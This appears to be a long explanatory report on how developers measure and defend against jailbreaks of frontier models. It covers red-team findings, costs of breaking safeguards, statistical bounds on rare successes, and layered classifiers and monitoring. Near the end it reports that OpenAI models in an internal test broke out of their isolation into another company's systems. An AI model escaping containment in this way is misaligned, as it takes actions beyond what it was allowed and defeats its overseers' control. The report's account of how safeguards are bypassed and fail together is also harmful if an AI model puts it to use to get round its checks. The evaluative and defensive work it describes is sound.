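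More importantly, the bound covers only attackers who use this toolkit at random, not adaptive attacks or tasks in which the model acts as an agent. FAR.AI's announcement called the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test checks whether common methods can break a model's safeguards, so passing it shows only that the developer has blocked the easy attacks.

### What people have found

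Experts working by hand have broken models that passed FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reported that the UK institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI tested the model later, so the updates may explain part of the difference. They may also do so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI tested in the week after the system card came out. Still, the two cases are a reason not to treat a clean leaderboard result as a prediction of what experts will find.

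The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows safeguards improving across two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse to the first model, but needed more than seven hours for the second and had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to take far longer. But it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

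The institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability, as measured by a science test, and its resistance to attack. It concluded that the developer's investment in safeguards mattered most. A red team's failure to break one of a company's models is therefore poor evidence about the next one, unless the company has kept the same protections in place.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its release. This means more than it would from an untested team, because one of the testers, the UK institute, had broken every earlier system it had reported on. Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the institute, several private organizations and its own staff, but did not say how many hours each group spent, what access each had or how each graded partial success. The company expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

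A few thousand hours is also little compared with the time users have. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If there were 200 million users and one in 100,000 spent an hour trying to break it, that would add up to 2,000 hours. Most would be much less skilled than the red team, but they would bring a wider range of ideas.

Researchers found narrower weaknesses soon after release. The bounty company 0DIN reported that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalog worked on Fable 5 within hours, though it did not say that any was universal. Amazon's researchers found their bypass of the cyber safeguards within days. Neither finding contradicts Anthropic's report on universal jailbreaks, but both show how much a statement limited to universal jailbreaks leaves out.

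In an earlier case, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's first classifiers, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The revised version refused fewer harmless requests than the prototype, so the second group had a different and perhaps easier target. The first group's failure would have been poor grounds for confidence in the revised version.

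Scores on individual attempts provide some of the information missing from reports about universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan tests models against a private set of jailbreak attacks designed to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Single attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, succeeded 1.4 percent of the time in chemistry and 2.9 percent in biology. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 and 6.2 percent. Such rates could help an attacker who needs one answer but would be much less useful to one who needs dozens of consistent answers.

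Developers also retest new models against old attacks. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. The retests can confirm that known weaknesses are gone, which matters because attackers try published methods first, but only the new attacks can reveal unreported weaknesses.

### What a price can and cannot measure

Testers disagree about whether the effort needed to find a jailbreak is the right measure. Its main advantage is that it can show progress even when testers always find one. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke both of the models it compared in 2025, so a pass-or-fail test would have rated them the same, but the second took about 40 times as much expert effort. Measuring effort can also inform a decision about release, as in the example safety case that the institute helped to write.

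But the price depends heavily on how testers calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 for cyber, Grok 4.5's weakest domain, which is the money FAR.AI spent on the domain divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The attacker in the table pays to confirm that a jailbreak works reliably and gets less credit for close variants. For that attacker, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains in which FAR.AI broke Grok. Timm and colleagues found that changing their assumptions altered the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models, so the prices are better for comparing models than for judging whether one is safe.

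FAR.AI's figures also count only API charges for someone who already has its toolkit, not the attacker's time or the cost of building the tools. They do not measure what an expert would spend to break in by another method. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, the six hours that the UK institute spent on GPT-5.5 would have cost $3,000, well below the $14,200 bound for models that passed the test. Attackers may also have accounts banned, but Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that resellers make bans cheap to get around. He suggested requiring a minimum deposit for each account, which would raise the cost of replacing banned accounts without requiring identity checks.

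What it took to find an attack also stops mattering once somebody shares the method. FAR.AI found some of the components of its successful attacks in public forums and code collections. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this with a discoverability score, which is highest for a method that is already public and zero for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted tester keeps confidential.

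Automation may lower the price even of jailbreaks that nobody shares. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, programs that adapt to a model's answers already account for most of the successes against the best-protected models. FAR.AI left such programs out because they need many requests to the target model, which is expensive. If running them gets cheaper, a model could become cheaper to break without any change to its safeguards, so a price measured in July may be out of date by December.

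Developers can use the same programs to find and fix weaknesses first, so automation need not favor attackers. Gleave doubted for most of a decade that anyone could make AI systems robust to such attacks, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage against users who want detailed harmful help over many exchanges. An attacker has to keep the model cooperating through thousands of words without alerting any monitor. He estimated that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, that is a large improvement on the ten minutes it took in 2025, but the estimate is his judgment and not the result of a timed test.

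Along with any price for breaking its model, the developer should report how long it usually takes to block a jailbreak after somebody publishes it. Two models might each cost $10,000 to break, but a developer that blocks a published method in a day leaves other attackers much less time to use it than one that takes a month.

### Who should search, and on what terms

A company's own staff know the safeguards best and can test them before anyone else has access. The Frontier Model Forum argued in 2025 that outside assessments complement this work but cannot replace it. But staff may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards, and their employer wants to release the product. Outsiders bring other methods and have less reason to stop when the results look good, though they need enough access to use those advantages.

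Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Access also varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, according to a study by the British defense think tank RUSI, as reported in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The study also found no agreed vocabulary for describing access. The claim "outside experts found no universal jailbreak" can therefore describe a two-day trial through the ordinary API or months of work with inside knowledge.

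One remedy is to let testers work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. The pilot did not cover the safeguards on the public API, but similar access would help there too, because testers could learn why an attack had failed and whether a small change would have made it succeed.

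The paper also proposes terms for publication. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text and say whether any deletion affected the conclusions. These terms are important because if a developer can block reports of successful attacks, the public will see mostly reports of failed ones, which will look more convincing than they are.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) also points out that results are harder to trust when evaluators cannot keep their own work private. A developer that can read the testers' prompts could train its model to refuse those particular prompts and pass the next test with little real improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks that would hold up even if the developer tried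 to deceive the auditors. It found that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in other industries, such as heavy reliance on non-public information.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who find jailbreaks uninvited have no safe and reliable way to report them, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Anthropic opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the model returned. Without such a program, a developer that has received no reports cannot tell whether researchers found nothing or had nowhere safe to send what they found.

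## Statistical bounds on rare successes

If none of a red team's attempts succeeds, the developer can use the number of attempts to calculate how high the true success rate might be. Even a low rate matters because real-world users can make far more attempts than an evaluation does. Anthropic wrote of its research on forecasting rare behavior that a jailbreak technique may fail thousands of times in an evaluation and then work after a million attempts in the real world.

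### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a long run of failures very unlikely, so a clean test is evidence against high values of p. By convention, the upper limit is the value of p that would produce a clean test only 5 percent of the time:

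(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read about a zero complication rate. A surgeon whose last 100 patients had no complications could still have a true rate of 3 percent.

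Even if 3,000 attempts to elicit a capability from a model all fail, the success rate could still be 0.1 percent. At that rate, a million attempts by users would produce about 1,000 successes.

A developer may want the chance of any success in a million attempts to stay below 5 percent. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, (1 − p)^1,000,000 must be at least 0.95, so p can be no higher than about 5.1 in 100 million. To lower the upper limit on p that far, the developer would need roughly 58 million tests without a success, or 58 for every attempt it expects from users.

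The number is so large partly because the developer has applied a 5 percent standard twice, once to the test results and once to the prediction about future attempts. It could combine the two by initially treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. It would then need about 19 million clean tests to be 95 percent sure that the next million attempts will all fail. After a million clean tests, it would put the chance that the next million attempts all fail at about one half.

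A leading developer could afford 58 million automated attempts, which would cost $580,000 at an assumed one cent each. Nobody could organize that many attempts by human experts, and automated attempts often provide less information than one would expect from their number.

### Attempts that count for less than one

Variations on one prompt tend to fail together, so each additional failure is weaker evidence than a failure of something new.

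Statisticians adjust for correlated attempts by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. If 3,000 attempts come in clusters of 100 with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, and the attempts count as about 144 independent ones. The upper limit on the success rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. A million attempts by users might then include up to about 20,000 successes instead of 1,000.

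A test with no successes cannot show how correlated the attempts in a cluster are, because every outcome is the same. The developer has to estimate the correlation from tests of an older model in which some attempts succeeded, or from a finer score that records how close each attempt came. If it has neither, it can count each cluster as one attempt. In the example, that leaves 30 attempts and an upper limit of about 10 percent on the success rate.

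The grader can also miss successes. If it misses one in ten at random, the detected success rate is 0.9 times the true rate, so the developer should divide the upper limit by 0.9. For 3,000 independent attempts, this raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 percent. But if the grader always misses one kind of harmful answer, such as help spread over several harmless-looking replies, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

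### The probability that one request succeeds

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the average success rate. But some requests are more likely to succeed than others, and the same request can get a different response each time because the model's output is partly random. The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that a single sampled response to it shows the harmful behavior.

If users send n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chance of at least one success is

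1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines aggregate risk as the chance that at least one request in a set succeeds. It equals one minus the product of the chances that each request fails. If each request has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the aggregate risk is about 9.5 percent for ten thousand requests. With a million requests, a success is almost certain, even though no single request looks dangerous.

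The aggregate risk would also be 9.5 percent if one request had an elicitation probability of 9.5 percent and the other 9,999 never worked. But a user who found that one request could repeat it and have better than a 90 percent chance of success within 24 tries. A developer therefore needs to know how the probabilities differ between requests as well as their average.

Testers who sample each request once will miss most low-probability successes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions without using a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9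 percent.

Some of those harmful answers may be grading errors, because an AI model judged them. If every answer were safe and each question were sampled 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer to about 63 percent of the questions. The results still show that one refusal is weak evidence about what the model will do on the thousandth try. An API user who sent the same forbidden request thousands of times would risk a ban, though many users sending it a few times each might not.

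Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If 10 of 100 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated elicitation probability is 10/100 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it but an outsider testing through the API cannot.

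### Forecasting the most dangerous request

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a four-step method to try to predict, from a much smaller test in which nothing went wrong, how dangerous the worst request will be after release.

1. Take a sample of requests and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, so that one in a million and one in 10,000 are clearly different.
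3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to the share that matches the number of requests expected after release. For 100,000 requests, this is the score that one request in 100,000 exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types. For one type, the Gumbel, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, which gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel pattern, by analogy with the regular way models' errors fall during training. This analogy is not a proof, so trust in the method has to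 rest on its results.

In symbols, let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. The fitted line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one request in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n, and log(1/n) = −log n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The last formula in the published paper has log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with log n + b.

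As an invented example of the forecast, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Roughly one request in 100 reaches the tenth-highest level, and one in 1,000 reaches the highest. A line through those two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
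|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The developer has seen no request with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of working, but it should expect the first 100,000 requests to include one that works about one time in 60. The formula as printed would give a forecast of 99.6 percent for 100,000 requests instead of 1.7 percent. The mistake is evidently only in the printed equation, since its forecasts would have been far too high to match the results that Jones and colleagues report.

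### How accurate the forecasts are

For the main experiments, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 requests about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues tested the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had no safety training. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made forecasts with a log-normal fit, which assumes the scores of all the requests follow a bell curve.

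The straight-line forecasts from the ten highest scores had a mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal forecasts. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, while the log-normal forecasts did so in 72 percent.

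Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. By that standard the method is a clear improvement. But if 72 percent of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude and the mean error was 1.7 orders, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer that relied on a single forecast would not know which group its forecast was in. Going from 100 to 1,000 test requests reduced the mean error by a factor of almost five.

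Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which can be calculated without sampling. A real user would accept the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked whether each answer contained a key term. The mean error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The experiment covered only topics on which the model still usually resisted, and an answer containing a key term isn't necessarily useful.

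All the models in the paper are now old, and no deployment in the experiments was more than a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasts for billions of requests would extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

In later work, Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error into parts. Random noise in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. An early version of their paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, called this the safe direction. The trend may also depart from the line beyond the tested range, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If users send a rare kind of request that the test happened to miss, the forecast will be too low, because the line describes only the other kinds.

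Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low, which is the unsafe direction, for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is far from a dangerous capability, but the prompts were natural.

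Their remedy is to train the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, since the model may learn to fail in ways the score does not count. A developer using this method would need tests that were not used in training.

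Measuring each request more precisely could also improve the forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding precise estimates for individual rare events into the method of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for 30 percent of a set of reworded questions to predict the worst risk in the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But they reworded each question 25 times before splitting the set at random, so almost every question had versions in both parts. Predicting the risk of new questions would have been harder.

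### Attackers do not sample at random

Every calculation so far assumes that future requests will come from the same distribution as the tested ones, meaning that each kind of request will be as common among users as it was in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. Their simulated attackers are non-adaptive. They write requests without looking at how the model responds, so they never build on a near miss.

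A real attacker can search for the request most likely to succeed. The average success rate weights each request's elicitation probability by how often that request occurs, so a request that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the average, however well it works. Suppose one request in a billion succeeds 90 percent of the time and all the others always fail. The average rate is then 0.9 in a billion, and 58 million random tests would almost certainly find nothing. An attacker who works out that request, or anyone they share it with, would succeed 90 percent of the time.

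Rewording a question can make a harmful answer much more likely, and an effective rewording may be easy to find. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful questions without trying to get past any safeguard. For one question, Microsoft's Phi-4 model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but a 19 percent chance with the most effective of 25 rewordings. A person who rephrased the question after each refusal could reach that rewording in minutes.

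Even precise methods for measuring rare failures depend on which distribution of prompts is chosen. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate small probabilities in stages. They sample prompts at random, keep those with the most extreme results, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If one in ten prompts at each stage reaches the next level, the estimated share of random prompts that reach the fourth level is one in 10,000. The method needs only API access and as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, which are a costly failure but not a dangerous capability. The estimates varied substantially with the source of the random prompts, and the paper warns against treating them as rates in real use.

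The most realistic test distribution is real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model in place of the old one. The predicted rates of unwanted behavior differed from the rates after release by a median factor of 1.5. But the method cannot measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, for which OpenAI recommends red-teaming and targeted tests.

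The replayed traffic also leaves out many of the people a misuse claim is about. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded API traffic. A careful attacker would probably refuse that permission or use the API. Even for ordinary users, one kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the model's tools faithfully.

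One way developers can respond to adaptive attackers is to search for the worst request themselves, although a failed search gives no upper limit. Jones and colleagues note that a search may also turn up requests so strange that no user would send them, or miss bad ones outside the range it covered. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that searching for inputs that trigger a rare output gave better probability estimates for small models than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, but concluded that stronger guarantees about the worst case would need new methods.

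Another response is to keep updating the forecast after release. The developer can measure elicitation probabilities on real requests, track the highest ones, and refit the line as users change their behavior. Jones and colleagues suggest that this could show how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This approach would work best against attackers who improve gradually. If an attacker develops a method elsewhere and uses it only once it works, the developer has no rising trend to extend.

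A developer can also set a separate limit for each class of attack. If it identifies five classes and makes 3,000 independent clean attempts in each, the limit for every class is 0.1 percent. These limits still hold if attackers switch to the class that was rarest in the test, whereas a limit on the average across classes might not. But each limit has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25 percent. To keep that overall chance at 5 percent with the same 0.1 percent limits, the developer would need about 4,600 clean attempts per class. Adding the five limits to estimate the total risk will probably give too high a figure, because the true rates are unlikely to all be at their limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about compounding pessimistic estimates in this way.

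Limits calculated for each class of request do not cover classes that nobody thought of, and attackers can still search for the worst request within a class. The developer can reduce the problem of attackers searching within a class by counting attackers instead of requests. None of the 183 people who attacked Anthropic's prototype classifiers found a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one attempt, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6 percent on the share of similar attackers who would find one. This limit accounts for attackers who adapt, because the people in the test could adapt their attacks.

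The limit is also much less reassuring than one based on thousands of prompts. If 10,000 similar people made a similar effort, as many as 160 might succeed, and a single success is enough if the person publishes the method. People who have more skill or time, or who learn from each other's failures, could succeed at a rate above 1.6 percent.

### An older problem in software

Engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) of operation without a failure.

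Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that no available method could establish such low failure rates for complex software before use. Finding and fixing faults did not solve the problem, because common faults show up early and fixing the rare ones that remain brings diminishing returns. In one military command system, running the software almost 12 times as long in testing increased the expected time between failures less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

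NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year, in a paper whose title calls it infeasible to quantify the reliability of life-critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 nonetheless highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

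An API developer has some advantages over an aircraft manufacturer. It can run millions of tests in parallel, and a failed safeguard in a test hurts nobody. It may also not need such a low failure rate, since a single harmful answer rarely leads to a catastrophe. But an API faces people who study its failures to find inputs that will cause more, which aircraft software usually does not.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long tests practical, so other doubts had become more important, including whether the program that judges the results is trustworthy. The same doubt applies to the 58 million automated attempts above. If there is a 5 percent chance that the grader cannot recognize an important kind of success, another 58 million attempts with the same grader will not reduce that chance.

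Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that the lowest failure rate a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence the developer wants. They rejected a common misreading of their earlier paper, that no one can demonstrate a failure rate below some fixed number. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, the developer can use the system with limited confidence or not use it. A looser requirement is also possible, at least for the first years of use, but then society has to decide how much risk to accept. Littlewood and Strigini wanted people to make that decision openly instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

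### Adding evidence from before the test

With Bayesian statistics, a developer expresses what it knew before a test as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible success rates, and then updates the prior with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines this approach for cases in which nobody has yet seen the event.

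If the developer treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand, a test with no successes gives almost the same 95 percent upper limit as the rule of three. A more informative prior can lower that limit. Suppose that 30,000 independent attempts on the previous model all failed under nearly the same safeguards, and that the developer counts them as 15,000 because the model has changed. If 3,000 attempts on the new model also fail, the limit is about 0.017 percent, compared with 0.1 percent from the new test alone. But the half weight is a judgment, and the earlier results contribute more to the lower limit than the new test does. A developer that uses such a prior should publish it, along with the limit from the new test alone.

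Some evidence bears on whether success is possible at all. For example, if a model never learned the dangerous information, no prompt can make it recall that information. The probability that success is impossible corresponds to what Littlewood and Strigini call the "probability of perfection" for software. Testing alone adds little to this probability. If a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an attack can never work and a 50 percent chance that it works once in a million attempts, 3,000 failed attempts raise the chance that it can never work to only 50.1 percent. It takes 3 million failed attempts to raise it to 95 percent. With a few thousand tests, nearly all the confidence has to come from the developer's prior reasons for thinking the attack is impossible.

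Prior evidence can also weaken the developer's claim. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, so a new model probably has one too unless its safeguards are much better. Suppose the chance is 90 percent, and a good red team would find an existing universal jailbreak 80 percent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls only to 64 percent. If a second team, equally good and fully independent, also finds nothing, the chance falls to 26 percent. If the second team used the same methods as the first, the chance would stay close to 64 percent.

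## Layers of blocking and monitoring

Developers combine several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* does not describe any of the available methods as wholly reliable. A combination can be much stronger than any single safeguard, but only if the safeguards fail on different attacks. Only safeguards that act before the user has the answer support the claim that users cannot elicit a capability.

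OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from systems it should not reach, blocking dangerous activity, and monitoring. Isolation matters most while a model is in research. Once the public can use the model, OpenAI relies mainly on training, classifiers and later investigation, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

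### What each layer does and when it acts

Refusal training shapes the model's answer as the model composes it. Developers give the model examples of good refusals to imitate, then reward the answers that people or other AI systems prefer. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

Classifiers check the requests and answers separately. The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds. A general language model instructed on what to look for is easy to set up, but slow and expensive when there is a lot to check. A model trained for the task usually costs less to run and can check an answer while the main model is still writing it. A probe is a much simpler classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. It costs very little and may detect a harmful answer even when the text looks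 harmless, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the main model.

OpenAI uses several of these layers at once, according to a summary of its GPT-5.6 safeguards by the security vendor NeuralTrust. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model then blocks the answer if it breaks the rules. Other classifiers read the model's internal activity. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to resume it.

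The fast classifier and the slower model make up a single layer, because the slower model checks only what the fast classifier passes on. An attack gets through if either misses it. If each catches 99 percent of the attacks it receives, the pair catches about 98 percent, slightly less than either would alone. The arrangement saves money and reduces false alarms, but an extra check makes a system harder to beat only if it can block attacks that the other checks let through.

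Later review is meant to catch misuse that the immediate checks missed. OpenAI has AI agents and people search for users who are trying to misuse its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An advantage is that they can combine signals from several accounts, as 日本時事新聞 reported. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break or get around the company's rules and safeguards may lose access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting a fake think tank after the operators had already used ChatGPT for the campaign.

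When someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can also retrain its classifiers to block it. This protects against later attempts, but the discoverer keeps the answers they already got.

| Layer | When it acts | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | While the model composes its answer | The model declines, or answers only the harmless part |
| Classifiers | Before and during the answer | The system blocks the request or cuts off the answer |
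| Review of logs | Hours to weeks later | The developer finds suspicious users and patterns |
| Account bans | After a flag or a review | The user loses the account |
| Retraining | Usually days after the developer learns of a jailbreak | The method stops working for later users |

Refusals and classifiers can keep a dangerous answer from reaching the user, so evidence about them bears directly on whether users can elicit the capability. Log review, bans and retraining mostly begin after an attempt. A developer that relies on these later measures should claim only that it will stop attackers, not that they cannot elicit the capability.

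Bans can still support the claim that a long project is impractical, because an attacker who needs 50 answers and loses an account after ten must get another to continue.

### When layers fail together

Suppose that each of two layers misses 1 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss the same attack 1 percent of 1 percent of the time, or once in 10,000. Two fairly ordinary safeguards would then stop 99.99 percent of attacks. If the failures are correlated, the result is worse:

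chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of attacks that each layer misses and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p at 1 percent, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that both layers miss an attack from 0.01 percent to about 0.11 percent, eleven times as high. With a correlation of 1, both layers miss the same attacks, so the chance is 1 percent and the second layer adds nothing.

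Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when some of them hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that versions written in complete isolation will still fail together more often than independence predicts, as long as some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a team's version fails on a given input. The teams work separately, so the chance that two versions both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

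chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a developer uses two layers of safeguards, and 90 percent of attacks are easy to catch. Each layer misses 0.1 percent of the easy attacks and 9.1 percent of the hard ones, or 1 percent of attacks overall. If the layers failed independently, 0.01 percent of attacks would get past both. In fact 0.083 percent do, about eight times as many, even though neither layer affects the other. An attacker who uses only hard attacks gets past both layers 0.83 percent of the time, 83 times as often as the developer would have calculated by assuming independence.

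Eckhardt and Lee assumed that an input that is hard for one version is equally hard for the other, but safeguards that work in different ways may have different weaknesses. The chance that both miss an attack is then the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between how hard attacks are for one and how hard they are for the other. If attacks that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer attacks than independent layers would.

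Two classifiers trained on the same examples probably share many weaknesses. A model may also share many weaknesses with a classifier that is another copy of it, an arrangement that the Frontier Model Forum lists among the options. This is a reason to combine a classifier that reads text with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same component. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from each other and from the internet, but both barriers were connected to one internal software service and failed through it, 日本時事新聞 reported. After a smaller breach in September, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that do not depend on each other. These barriers were built to contain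 research models, not to restrict customers, but an API can have the same weakness. For example, if one service decides which checks apply to each account, an error in it could switch off several layers at once.

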